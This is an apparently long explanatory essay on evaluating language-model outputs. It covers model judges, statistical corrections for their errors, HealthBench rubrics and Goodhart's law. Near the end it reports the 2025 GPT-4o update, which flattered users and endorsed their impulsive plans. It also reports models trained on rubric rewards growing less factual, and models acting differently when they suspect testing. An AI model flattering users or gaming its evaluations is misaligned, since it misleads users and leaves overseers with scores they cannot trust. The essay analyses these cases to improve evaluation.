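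Models are poorly suited to judging factual accuracy without a source, because they have to rely on their own knowledge and may share the gaps of the model they are judging. They do this well when given a reference or search results. Fluency and coherence are more promising than the correlations suggest, but an evaluator should test the judge on texts that actually differ in these attributes before trusting its scores.

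The depth of an expert argument is even harder to measure. The judges in the legal study agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present, but nearly every step was present, so a judge that marked every step as present would have done as well. There is no good evidence that the judges were right about how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had carried out the steps, which is what a lawyer would care about.

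Models are least suited to judging attributes on which a specific person is the authority. A model can estimate whether most readers would find an explanation clear, but whether the explanation helped a particular user with her problem depends on facts about her that may not appear in the conversation.

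## How should human and model assessments be combined?

Model judges can score every output, but people have to check some of the scores to find out how often the judges are wrong. Evaluators therefore usually have models do most of the scoring, while people choose and define the attributes, label a sample of outputs, settle disputed cases and check from time to time whether anything has changed.

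Few attributes need every part of this arrangement.

| Attribute | What people do | What a model judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Length, format, passing a set of tests | Define the rule and check the program now and then | Nothing |
| Correctness against a reference | Write the references and label a small sample | Scores everything |
| Clarity or tone for a general audience | Label a sample, using raters who resemble the readers | Scores everything, with a correction |
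| Whether an answer helped a particular user | The user rates it | Nothing |
| Depth of an expert argument | Experts rate every output that matters | Nothing, until a check shows that its scores track the experts' |
| Harm to a social group | Members of the group help define it, label a sample and settle serious cases | Flags likely cases |

People always have to choose and define the attribute. A model can draft the definition, but a person has to decide whether it captures what users value. If people only need an average, they don't have to settle disputes, because they can correct an average statistically without finding the individual mistakes. If the score determines what happens to a single output, such as whether a company sends a reply to a customer, someone should look at the doubtful cases. An evaluation that runs only once doesn't need checks for change.

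### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its assistant's answers are good. A model judge reads 2,000 answers and passes 80% of them. People label a separate sample, which shows that the judge accepts 95% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity). The 80% therefore includes some bad answers and leaves out some good ones:

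judge's pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the misclassification correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. As a check, the judge would accept 95% of those good answers (73% of all answers) and 30% of the bad ones (another 7%), which adds up to 80%.

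The same judge would overestimate a model's pass rate when the true rate is below 86% and underestimate it when the true rate is above 86%. It would also shrink differences between models, so a 10-point gap in true pass rates would appear as a gap of only 6.5 points.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the company has only estimated the two error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

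variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/B + t² × g(1 − g)/G] / (g + b − 1)²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* answers and *t* is the corrected rate. The judge's sensitivity *g* is measured on *G* answers that people labelled good, and its specificity *b* on *B* answers they labelled bad. The table applies the formula to the example, with equal numbers of good and bad answers.

| Human labels behind the error rates | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
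|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 74% to 80% |
| 1,000 | 73% to 81% |
| 200 | 70% to 83% |
| 100 | 68% to 86% |

For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly adjusted version, which would give about 71% to 85% with 200 labels. Without correction, the company would report 78% to 82%, a much narrower range that excludes the best estimate of 77%. Running the judge on more answers hardly helps. With 200 labels, running it on a million answers would only reduce the margin from 6.6 points to 6.0.

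The company might do better to ignore the judge. If people labelled 200 random answers and the company reported the share they passed, the margin of error would be 5.8 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than 85% of the time for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

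### Prediction-powered inference

The misclassification correction uses the human labels only to learn about the judge, although they also contain direct evidence about the answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. In the example it could work like this:

1. People label 200 answers chosen at random and pass 156 of them, or 78%.
2. The judge scores the same 200 answers and passes 164, or 82%.
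3. The judge scores 2,000 other answers and passes 80%.
4. The judge was 4 points too generous on the labelled answers, so the company subtracts 4 points from 80% and gets 76%.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) calls the adjustment in the last step a rectifier. The method works for average ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts, provided that an average makes sense on the rating scale.

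A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

The judge passed 82% of the labelled answers and 80% of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than average, so the human figure of 78% should be lowered by an amount that depends on the weight λ. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The weight that minimises the variance is about 0.66, so the estimate is 78% + 0.66 × (80% − 82%), or 76.7%.

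With the judge's error rates from the example, the margin is about 4.4 points. People working alone would need about 350 labels to match that margin, so the judge saves about 150. If the judge scores many more outputs than people label, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The correlation in the example is 0.68, so the judge could save at most 47% of the labels.

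Adding model judgments can save far fewer human labels when the comparisons are subjective. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers. If the two options were equally common, that would be a correlation of about 0.37, which would save only 13% of the labels. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports a set of tasks on which earlier versions of prediction-powered inference produced intervals 91% to 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, while its own version produced intervals 85% as wide. The paper equates the 85% figure with 60% fewer labels, but width is normally inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the saving would be about 28%.

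A poor judge harms the estimate less in prediction-powered inference than in the misclassification correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that as the judge approaches guessing, λ approaches 0 and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The misclassification correction divides by a number close to zero in that case, which greatly magnifies small errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two in large samples.

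Its main requirement is that the labelled outputs be a random sample of those under evaluation. The result will be biased if, for example, a model gets three-quarters of its answers right but the company evaluates it using an old labelled set in which half the answers are right. Lee and colleagues point out that the misclassification correction would still work in this case, as long as the judge's two error rates have stayed the same.

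Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for every model. The test used two judges and two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma's lead, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
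| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong answer much worse, and both intervals excluded zero. The judges were far better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates fitted both models. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

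Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model it judges. This number is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when judging Gemma's answers and 0.38 when judging Qwen's. Using the same correction for both models can mislead even when these values are similar. In mathematics, the difference between the values could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were almost tied. An evaluator who compares models should therefore label some outputs from each.

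### Which outputs should people label?

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it can contain few bad answers. In the example, 200 random answers would include only about 46 bad ones. The company could instead label 100 of the 1,600 answers the judge accepted and 100 of the 400 it rejected. With the same error rates, people would find about 9 bad answers in the first group and 81 in the second, which gives the company nearly twice as many bad answers to study.

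The company then has to weight the labels. People passed only 110 of the 200 answers, or 55%, because rejected answers are overrepresented in the sample. Each label from the accepted group stands for 16 answers and each from the rejected group for 4, so the estimate is (91 × 16 + 19 × 4) / 2,000, or about 77%. Its margin of error is slightly wider than if the company had sampled the two groups in proportion to their size.

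Evaluators can also divide outputs by topic, language or difficulty, and correct the judge separately in each group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* reports considerably narrower confidence intervals from this approach. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let those rates vary between groups. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that the evaluator can discard the judge's other labels.

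It makes sense to have people label the outputs on which several model judges disagree, since these are often the hard cases. But judges also make many of the same mistakes, and people would never see those outputs if they labeled only the disagreements. Some of the human labels should therefore always come from outputs on which the judges agree.

### When may a model replace human raters?

A company that already pays several people to rate each output may want to know whether a model could replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision. At least three people and the model label the same outputs, usually 50 to 100. The evaluator then leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each output, whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the remaining people.

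Suppose the raters are experts, and the evaluator leaves out one of them, Ana. On 100 outputs, Ana is closer to the other raters on 20, the model is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so Ana does at least as well as the model on 85% of outputs, and the model does at least as well as Ana on 80%. Because the model is cheaper, it gets an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for other trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. The model beats Ana if its deficit is smaller than the allowance by more than chance would explain. Here the deficit is 5 points, which is small enough for the model to beat her. The evaluator repeats this for each rater, correcting for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

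The result depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model failed with an allowance below 5 points and nearly all passed with one above 30. They suggest the largest allowances when the raters are experts, because expert labels cost the most. That makes sense for saving money but is questionable in medicine, where mistakes also do more harm. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher justifies them.

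They tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed, though sometimes only with a particular style of prompt. Results also varied by attribute. For photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed on attributes related to colour, but the models did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

A model can also pass without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. People gave 89% of the news summaries in one dataset the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B, a weak model that also gave mostly top scores, matched people's consistency scores best, even though its scores across all four attributes had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

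The test needs the same people to label a shared set of outputs, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the mixed labels must have an alpha reliably above 0.67.

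With one standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt, though picking the best of several prompts on the same data inflates the pass rate. Results depended more on the task than on the model, with every model passing at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none at rating persuasiveness.

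One dataset of images also had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is less informative when people barely agree, since even a model that answers at random can pass if human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement is below 0.2.

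A model that passes is about as good as one more rater from the same pool, so it can make mistakes, as those raters do. An evaluator who needs an accurate pass rate should still correct the model's scores.

### Should a judge imitate its annotators?

If a model judge disagrees with people, an evaluator can train it to score more as they do. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a shopping chatbot. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers wanted the judges to learn the annotation policy, or how people score in practice, which may differ from the written instructions.

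They used soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and places 32 learned vectors in front of its input. The vectors work like extra words in the prompt, except that training can set them to values that match no real word. Training on 9,615 replies improved agreement with people for all four open models and all three attributes. The best model, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.6 Terra did, although the GPT model had only a short rubric and no such training.

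Much of the improvement in agreement with people came from learning how to use the scale. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B's alpha with people on toxicity was −0.54, partly because it reversed the scale. Giving it the longer guidelines that the annotators had used raised alpha to 0.64, and training raised it to about 0.75. An evaluator should therefore try the full guidelines before paying for thousands of labels.

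Imitation also copies the annotators' mistakes. Crowdworkers tend to overlook factual errors in confident answers, so a judge trained on their ratings may do the same. The methods in this section would not reveal the problem, because both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

A judge can also match most annotators and still misrepresent some of them. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always predicts the majority's label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found that four models passed when tested against all the annotators pooled together, but three failed when tested against Latinx annotators alone. Han and colleagues found four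 judges that agreed unusually closely with people, but leave open whether such judges are more reliable or oversimplify difficult cases.

Whether a model judge should imitate human raters depends on the attribute. For tone or clarity, the evaluator wants to measure the intended readers' reactions, so the judge should match them, including their quirks. For factual accuracy, the judge should match the evidence, and the evaluator should have experts correct a sample of the labels before she trains on any of them. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for when only one expert is available, which compares how well the model and less qualified raters match that expert. For harm to a group, the judge should match the assessments of the people at risk, even if most annotators see nothing wrong.

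### When to recalibrate

A correction is valid only for the judge, the model and the standard that produced it.

| What changed | What to do | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, its version or its prompt | Run the new judge on the outputs that people have already labelled and recalculate the correction | None |
| The evaluated model | Label a random sample of the new model's outputs | Needed |
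| The users, their requests or the guidelines | Update the definition, relabel some old outputs and label some new ones | Needed |

A change of judge is the easiest change to handle, as Fiedler notes, because the old labels still apply. A judge with a learned prompt is an exception. Janusko and colleagues trained a separate prompt for each model and did not test whether a prompt trained for one model works with another, so a new judge probably needs new training, though that training can reuse the old labels.

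A change in the evaluated model is more dangerous, especially if the developer trained it to score well with the judge. Suppose the new version of the company's assistant still gives 77% good answers, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge now rejects only 50% of them. The judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 85%. If the company applies the old correction, it will report that the share of good answers has risen from 77% to 84%.

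A small audit could easily miss this. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about 23 bad ones, enough to estimate how often the judge rejects bad answers only to within about 19 points. The company should label extra answers that the judge rejects, along with some it accepts, and weight them as before.

When users or guidelines change, relabelling some old outputs shows whether the standard has changed too. If people now fail answers they used to pass, the company needs new labels even if the judge and the assistant are the same.

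## What should give way when the three properties conflict?

Pertinence should give way last, because even a precise score can't help users if it measures something they don't care about. A rough score may still change what they do if the attribute matters to them. An evaluator can work with an imperfect definition or a noisy measurement if she admits the weakness and doesn't use the scores to rank similar models.

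Suppose a company sells a homework tutor built on a language model. Parents mainly want their children to be able to solve the next problem alone. The company could run into these conflicts:

| Conflict | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to measure but unimportant | Share of answers under 150 words | Leave it out of the overall score |
| Important but hard to measure | Whether the pupil learned anything | Test a small sample of pupils later, and look for a cheaper measure that tracks the results |
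| Sharply defined, but no longer what users meant | "Encourages thinking", defined as asking a question before giving the answer | Keep the rule as one sign among several, and have teachers read some answers |

The last conflict is the hardest to notice because the score's name stays the same when its definition changes. A tutor that asks "Ready?" and then gives away the solution meets the new definition, and a parent who sees 98% for "encourages thinking" has no reason to suspect that the tutor is giving away solutions.

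### Five properties from decision analysis

Decision analysts faced these conflicts long before anyone evaluated language models. They help organisations choose between options such as factory sites that differ in cost and pollution. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) argue that people typically think too little about how to measure their objectives, and propose five desirable properties for an attribute.

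Their vocabulary differs slightly from that of model evaluation. In their terms, an objective is what someone wants, such as accurate answers, and an "attribute" is the scale used to measure it, such as the number of false statements per answer, so their list is partly about metrics.

| Property | What it demands | A scale that lacks it | Closest property in the IBM survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Each score has one clear meaning | "Mostly accurate", which could mean one false statement or five | Clearly defined |
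| Comprehensive | The scale covers every outcome that could occur | A harm scale that ends at "offensive", with no level for instructions to make a poison | None |
| Direct | The score describes the outcome people care about | The number of sources cited, when the concern is whether the statements are true | Pertinent, in part |
| Operational | People can obtain the score in practice and weigh it against other goals | Whether a pupil will remember the explanation in ten years | Measurable |
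| Understandable | The people who use the score know what it means | A perplexity of 14, reported to a hospital manager | Clearly defined, in part |

The survey's most serious omission is comprehensiveness. An attribute can be pertinent, clearly defined and measurable even if its scale leaves out the worst outcomes. The survey also doesn't distinguish a direct measure from a proxy, so counting citations could seem to satisfy all three properties as long as users care about accuracy.

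A well-defined attribute may still not be "understandable". Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, ask that objectives have a clear meaning for everyone in the group making the decision. Trained raters may consistently apply a definition that the manager choosing a model can't follow.

An evaluator has to establish pertinence before looking for a scale with the five properties. These properties describe only how well a scale measures an objective, and a scale can have all five while measuring an objective that nobody should care about.

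### Natural, proxy and constructed attributes

Keeney and Gregory also distinguish natural, proxy and constructed attributes. A *natural attribute* is a scale in general use that people already understand, such as word count for an answer's length or seconds for a user's wait. Most qualities of text, such as tact, have no natural attribute.

A *proxy attribute* measures something that tends to accompany the objective. An evaluator who cares about factuality might count cited sources, because answers with sources may be more accurate. The count is exact and easy to get, but she gives up directness, since a model can cite a real article that doesn't support its claim.

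A *constructed attribute* is a scale that someone builds for a particular purpose. On a scale for the clarity of medical advice, level 1 might mean that a patient would not know what to do next, level 3 that they would know after rereading, and level 5 that they would know at once. This scale describes the evaluator's concern more directly than a count of long words would. But the evaluator has to write the levels, and assessors have to judge which level each answer belongs to.

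Whether a number is a natural scale or a proxy depends on the objective. Word count, for example, is a natural scale for length but a proxy for thoroughness. When an evaluator can't find a natural scale, a constructed one is usually better than a proxy if she has the resources to build it, partly because people are bad at deciding how much weight to give a proxy.

### People give proxies too much weight

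*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) tested this with choices about pollution control. Each participant first weighed the cost of a policy against the amount of illness that pollution would cause, and then against the level of emissions, which mattered only as an indirect measure of illness.

The two sets of answers should be consistent. Suppose someone would pay $1 million to prevent ten illnesses, and 100 tonnes of emissions cause ten illnesses on average. If we ignore her attitude to risk, removing 100 tonnes should also be worth about $1 million to her. Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than their own views about illness justified. The bias was large enough to cause substantially worse choices in a simulated policy decision.

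Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. People might replace the uncertain amount of illness with their best guess, assume the worst case, or rely on a general sense of which goal matters more. The third explanation fitted best. Someone who thinks health is more important than money gives emissions a high weight without working out how much a given reduction would improve health.

Something similar could easily happen with generated text. Suppose a company would give up 2 points on a clarity scale to raise the share of true statements by 10 percentage points. If moving from few citations to many raises that share by only 2 percentage points, the move is worth 0.4 points of clarity. A manager who reasons that "accuracy matters more than style" will probably give citations far more weight than that.

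The experiment was about pollution, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be for text. To address the bias, whatever its size, an evaluator should decide how much she values the objective itself, then use data to estimate how much the proxy reveals about it.

### How data scientists compromise on validity

In practice, people often compromise on validity first. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight from education and seven from healthcare, about how they chose what their models should predict. The concepts, such as a student's "engagement" or a patient's need for care, were as vague as many attributes of text. The data scientists usually had to represent them with data collected for another purpose.

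They balanced validity against four practical criteria:

| Criterion | A compromise from the interviews |
|---|---|
| Predictive performance | One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function |
| Simplicity | A team that scored school essays gave up a more sophisticated model because its code was less dependable |
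| Resources | A team behind a mathematics tutor made do with the few test scores it had, because more tests would take up lesson time |
| Portability, or how easily the measure transfers to other places | A participant used coarse information about animals' health so that the model would work in different veterinary clinics |

The switch to kidney function shows how such a compromise can undermine a project. The model's inputs included measurements closely related to kidney function, so its predictions may have added little to what those measurements already showed. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

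Participants were strict about predictive performance and flexible about validity. One refused to continue with any project whose model scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of prediction. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance is easy to reduce to a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence. They found signs of what they call *standard erosion*, in which a team lowers its standards a little with each revision. They suggest setting a minimum for every criterion before the work begins, so that a team has a reason to stop when it can't meet one.

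Some of the compromises were sensible. One team wanted to know whether changes to its learning software helped poor readers, but only a few schools had proper reading scores. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from pupils' work on an early lesson, compared the estimates with the scores it had, and then used the model more widely. The homework company could do the same with its small sample of later tests.

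Another participant abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease. Only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results, so the model might have failed on everyone else, and the team could not solve this problem.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited 15 people through professional contacts and relied on their accounts of their own work. The participants were also building models to predict outcomes, mostly from existing records. People who evaluate generated text can usually collect new ratings, so they have less excuse for settling for the data they already have.

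### How HealthBench turns a broad judgment into a checklist

A rubric is a constructed attribute written as a checklist. A prominent example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 per conversation.

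Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The model under test answers the last message in the conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the answer against each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available.

Here is an invented example, in which a parent asks how to treat a child with flu:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +10 | Met | Met |
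| Asks about other illnesses and medicines | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how much the child should drink | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children with flu | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Answer A wins despite its dangerous advice because points for good content can make up for a serious mistake. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, limits this by giving no credit to answers that meet too few of their 30 criteria, but a thorough answer with one dangerous sentence would still get credit. An evaluator who considers some mistakes unacceptable should make them automatic failures instead of subtracting points.

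The checklist does make the evaluation clearer, because a reader who sees a score of 0.50 can look up which conditions the answer failed and dispute any that seem wrong. A single rating for "quality" would not allow this. Shah, a researcher on the medical benchmark MedHELM, called the approach "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

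The choice of conditions is harder to defend. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for including one condition or weighting it more heavily than another. *GAPS* derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to justify, but guidelines may cover little of what a worried parent needs to hear.

### Do physicians agree with the scores?

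OpenAI had physicians check whether answers met 34 criteria that recur across conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In most cases, two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

OpenAI used macro F1 to measure how well GPT-4.1 matched the physicians. This statistic averages the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met", each calculated as it was for the examiners who judged dogs' eyes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the test on part of the data. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another, and a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.698.

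So the models agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but that is a modest standard. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two graders who assigned labels at random at that rate would score 0.50, so 0.709 is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The physicians' check also covers little of the benchmark. It left out criteria that apply to only one conversation, which made up 85% of the criteria in the large part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. Such criteria may be easier to judge because they often name a specific fact, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they are the right criteria.

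More precise wording might not remove much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between the criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing information had a clearer link to disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% where there was no such gap and 13% where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself.

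An evaluator may therefore gain more by adding the patient's age and medication to a test case than by rewriting the criterion again. The gain will probably be small, though, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist can be clear and still miss the error that matters most. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 medical questions from HealthBench. Another model inserted one error at a time and left the rest of the text unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a failure to send a patient to hospital. One planted error was a hundredfold overdose.

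Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers, two reviewers to a pair. In 80% of the reviews, they thought the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on HealthBench was an identical score for both versions.

Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would reach 1, and guessing 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

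The scores reflected an error better when the people who wrote the criteria could foresee it. A physician who writes criteria for a question about chest pain will probably require the answer to recommend urgent care, so an answer that tells the patient to wait loses points. But no physician can list every wrong dose a model might invent. Errors in doses and numerical cut-offs were among those the scores reflected least, although the clinical reviewers agreed strongly that such errors matter.

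A general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers more errors, but it relies on the grader knowing enough medicine to recognise them. In a separate test with known wrong answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts from a set of detailed rubrics. On the hardest cases, the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Specific criteria thus make a rubric more sensitive to the errors they name.

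Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each type of error they had planted. The grader then detected 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones that were not in its training data.

Another method checked individual claims against search results. On 380 pairs with tied scores, it flagged about 78% of the planted errors. However, it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those claims were wrong.

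These figures show that a high HealthBench score can't establish that an answer is safe. They don't measure how often HealthBench overlooks errors in ordinary use, because planted errors may differ from the ones models make by themselves. Evaluators of a medical assistant should report a separate fact check next to the rubric score, even if that check raises false alarms that a person has to resolve.

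### When a measure becomes a target

The gaps in a measure matter more once someone tries to improve the score. Goodhart's law is usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and random error, both normally distributed with equal variance, so the score's reliability is 0.5. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because very high scores tend to include positive errors. A developer who generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore overestimate the improvement.

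Training can make the problem worse because it changes the answers. Accurate answers may cite more sources than inaccurate ones when nobody rewards citations. If a developer rewards them, the model can learn to add irrelevant sources, which raises the count without improving accuracy.

One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues faced this problem with automatic essay marking. The team tuned its model to maximise agreement with human markers, measured by weighted kappa, but the model almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get a six, with almost no chance of success. The team then chose a different measure, which balanced accuracy with some chance of a top mark.

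OpenAI had a much larger failure with ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the ratings may not have been the only cause. But the ratings measure whether a user liked an answer, and people often like being agreed with.

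Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm this, and it released the model anyway. It later said that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

Developers now also use rubrics as training rewards, which risks training models to say more without discouraging errors that the rubric doesn't cover. An answer can earn points for each listed item it includes, but it loses points for a false statement only if a criterion covers it. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* uses, 70% of the criteria describe content that an answer should include.

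There is some evidence that this happens. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which showed that training on rubric rewards can make answers more complete but less factual. They also cite two methods of training on rubrics, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, that improved models' HealthBench scores. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics and can miss the same kinds of error, so those improvements are less reassuring than they seem. A developer who trains on one rubric should test the model with a different kind of instrument, such as a check against sources or expert review.

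Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often consider this possibility.

### Should evaluators keep only what they can check?

One response is to score only attributes that an assessor can check against explicit conditions. A developer can contest a failed condition but has little basis for contesting a 3 out of 5 for "wisdom". Broad ratings also reflect things other than the attribute being rated. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors in confident answers, and people's standards for an acceptable answer rose as models improved. A team that is free to reinterpret a vague attribute can also lower its standards without noticing.

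The attributes people can check are not a representative sample of those that matter. HELM left out user experience because it can't be measured from a model's output. If developers then improve their models on the attributes that remain, the missing ones may get worse without the decline showing up in any score. The GPT-4o update is good evidence for this argument, because testers had a vague bad feeling about the model that proved right even though the precise measurements were misleading. It is only one case, though, and a company has little reason to publish the cases where its testers' bad feeling turned out to be wrong.

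The better choice depends on what the evaluator will do with the result. To rank similar models or train one, she needs scores that are repeatable and hard to inflate, so she should rely on checkable attributes as far as possible. To decide whether a model is ready for release, she also needs to find problems that nobody listed in advance. An open question such as "Is anything wrong with this answer?" works well for that, though it is badly suited to ranking or training.

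Vague judgments should therefore be able to delay a release without counting towards a model's score. If several testers independently say that a new version feels worse, the developer should find out why before releasing it. The testers should compare it with the old version without knowing which is which, since they may just dislike change. The developer should also record how often these warnings turn out to be justified, because testers who object to every update provide no information.

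When a complaint recurs, the evaluator can turn it into a defined attribute, as happened with sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, but Kirk and colleagues used a model judge to score it on a ten-point scale in *PRISM-X*. Once developers train against such a score, however, it can be distorted like any other target, so people still need to read some of the answers without a checklist.

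## How is a set of attributes chosen for a task?

Attributes that are each good can still form a bad set, because two of them may measure the same thing or all of them may miss something users need.

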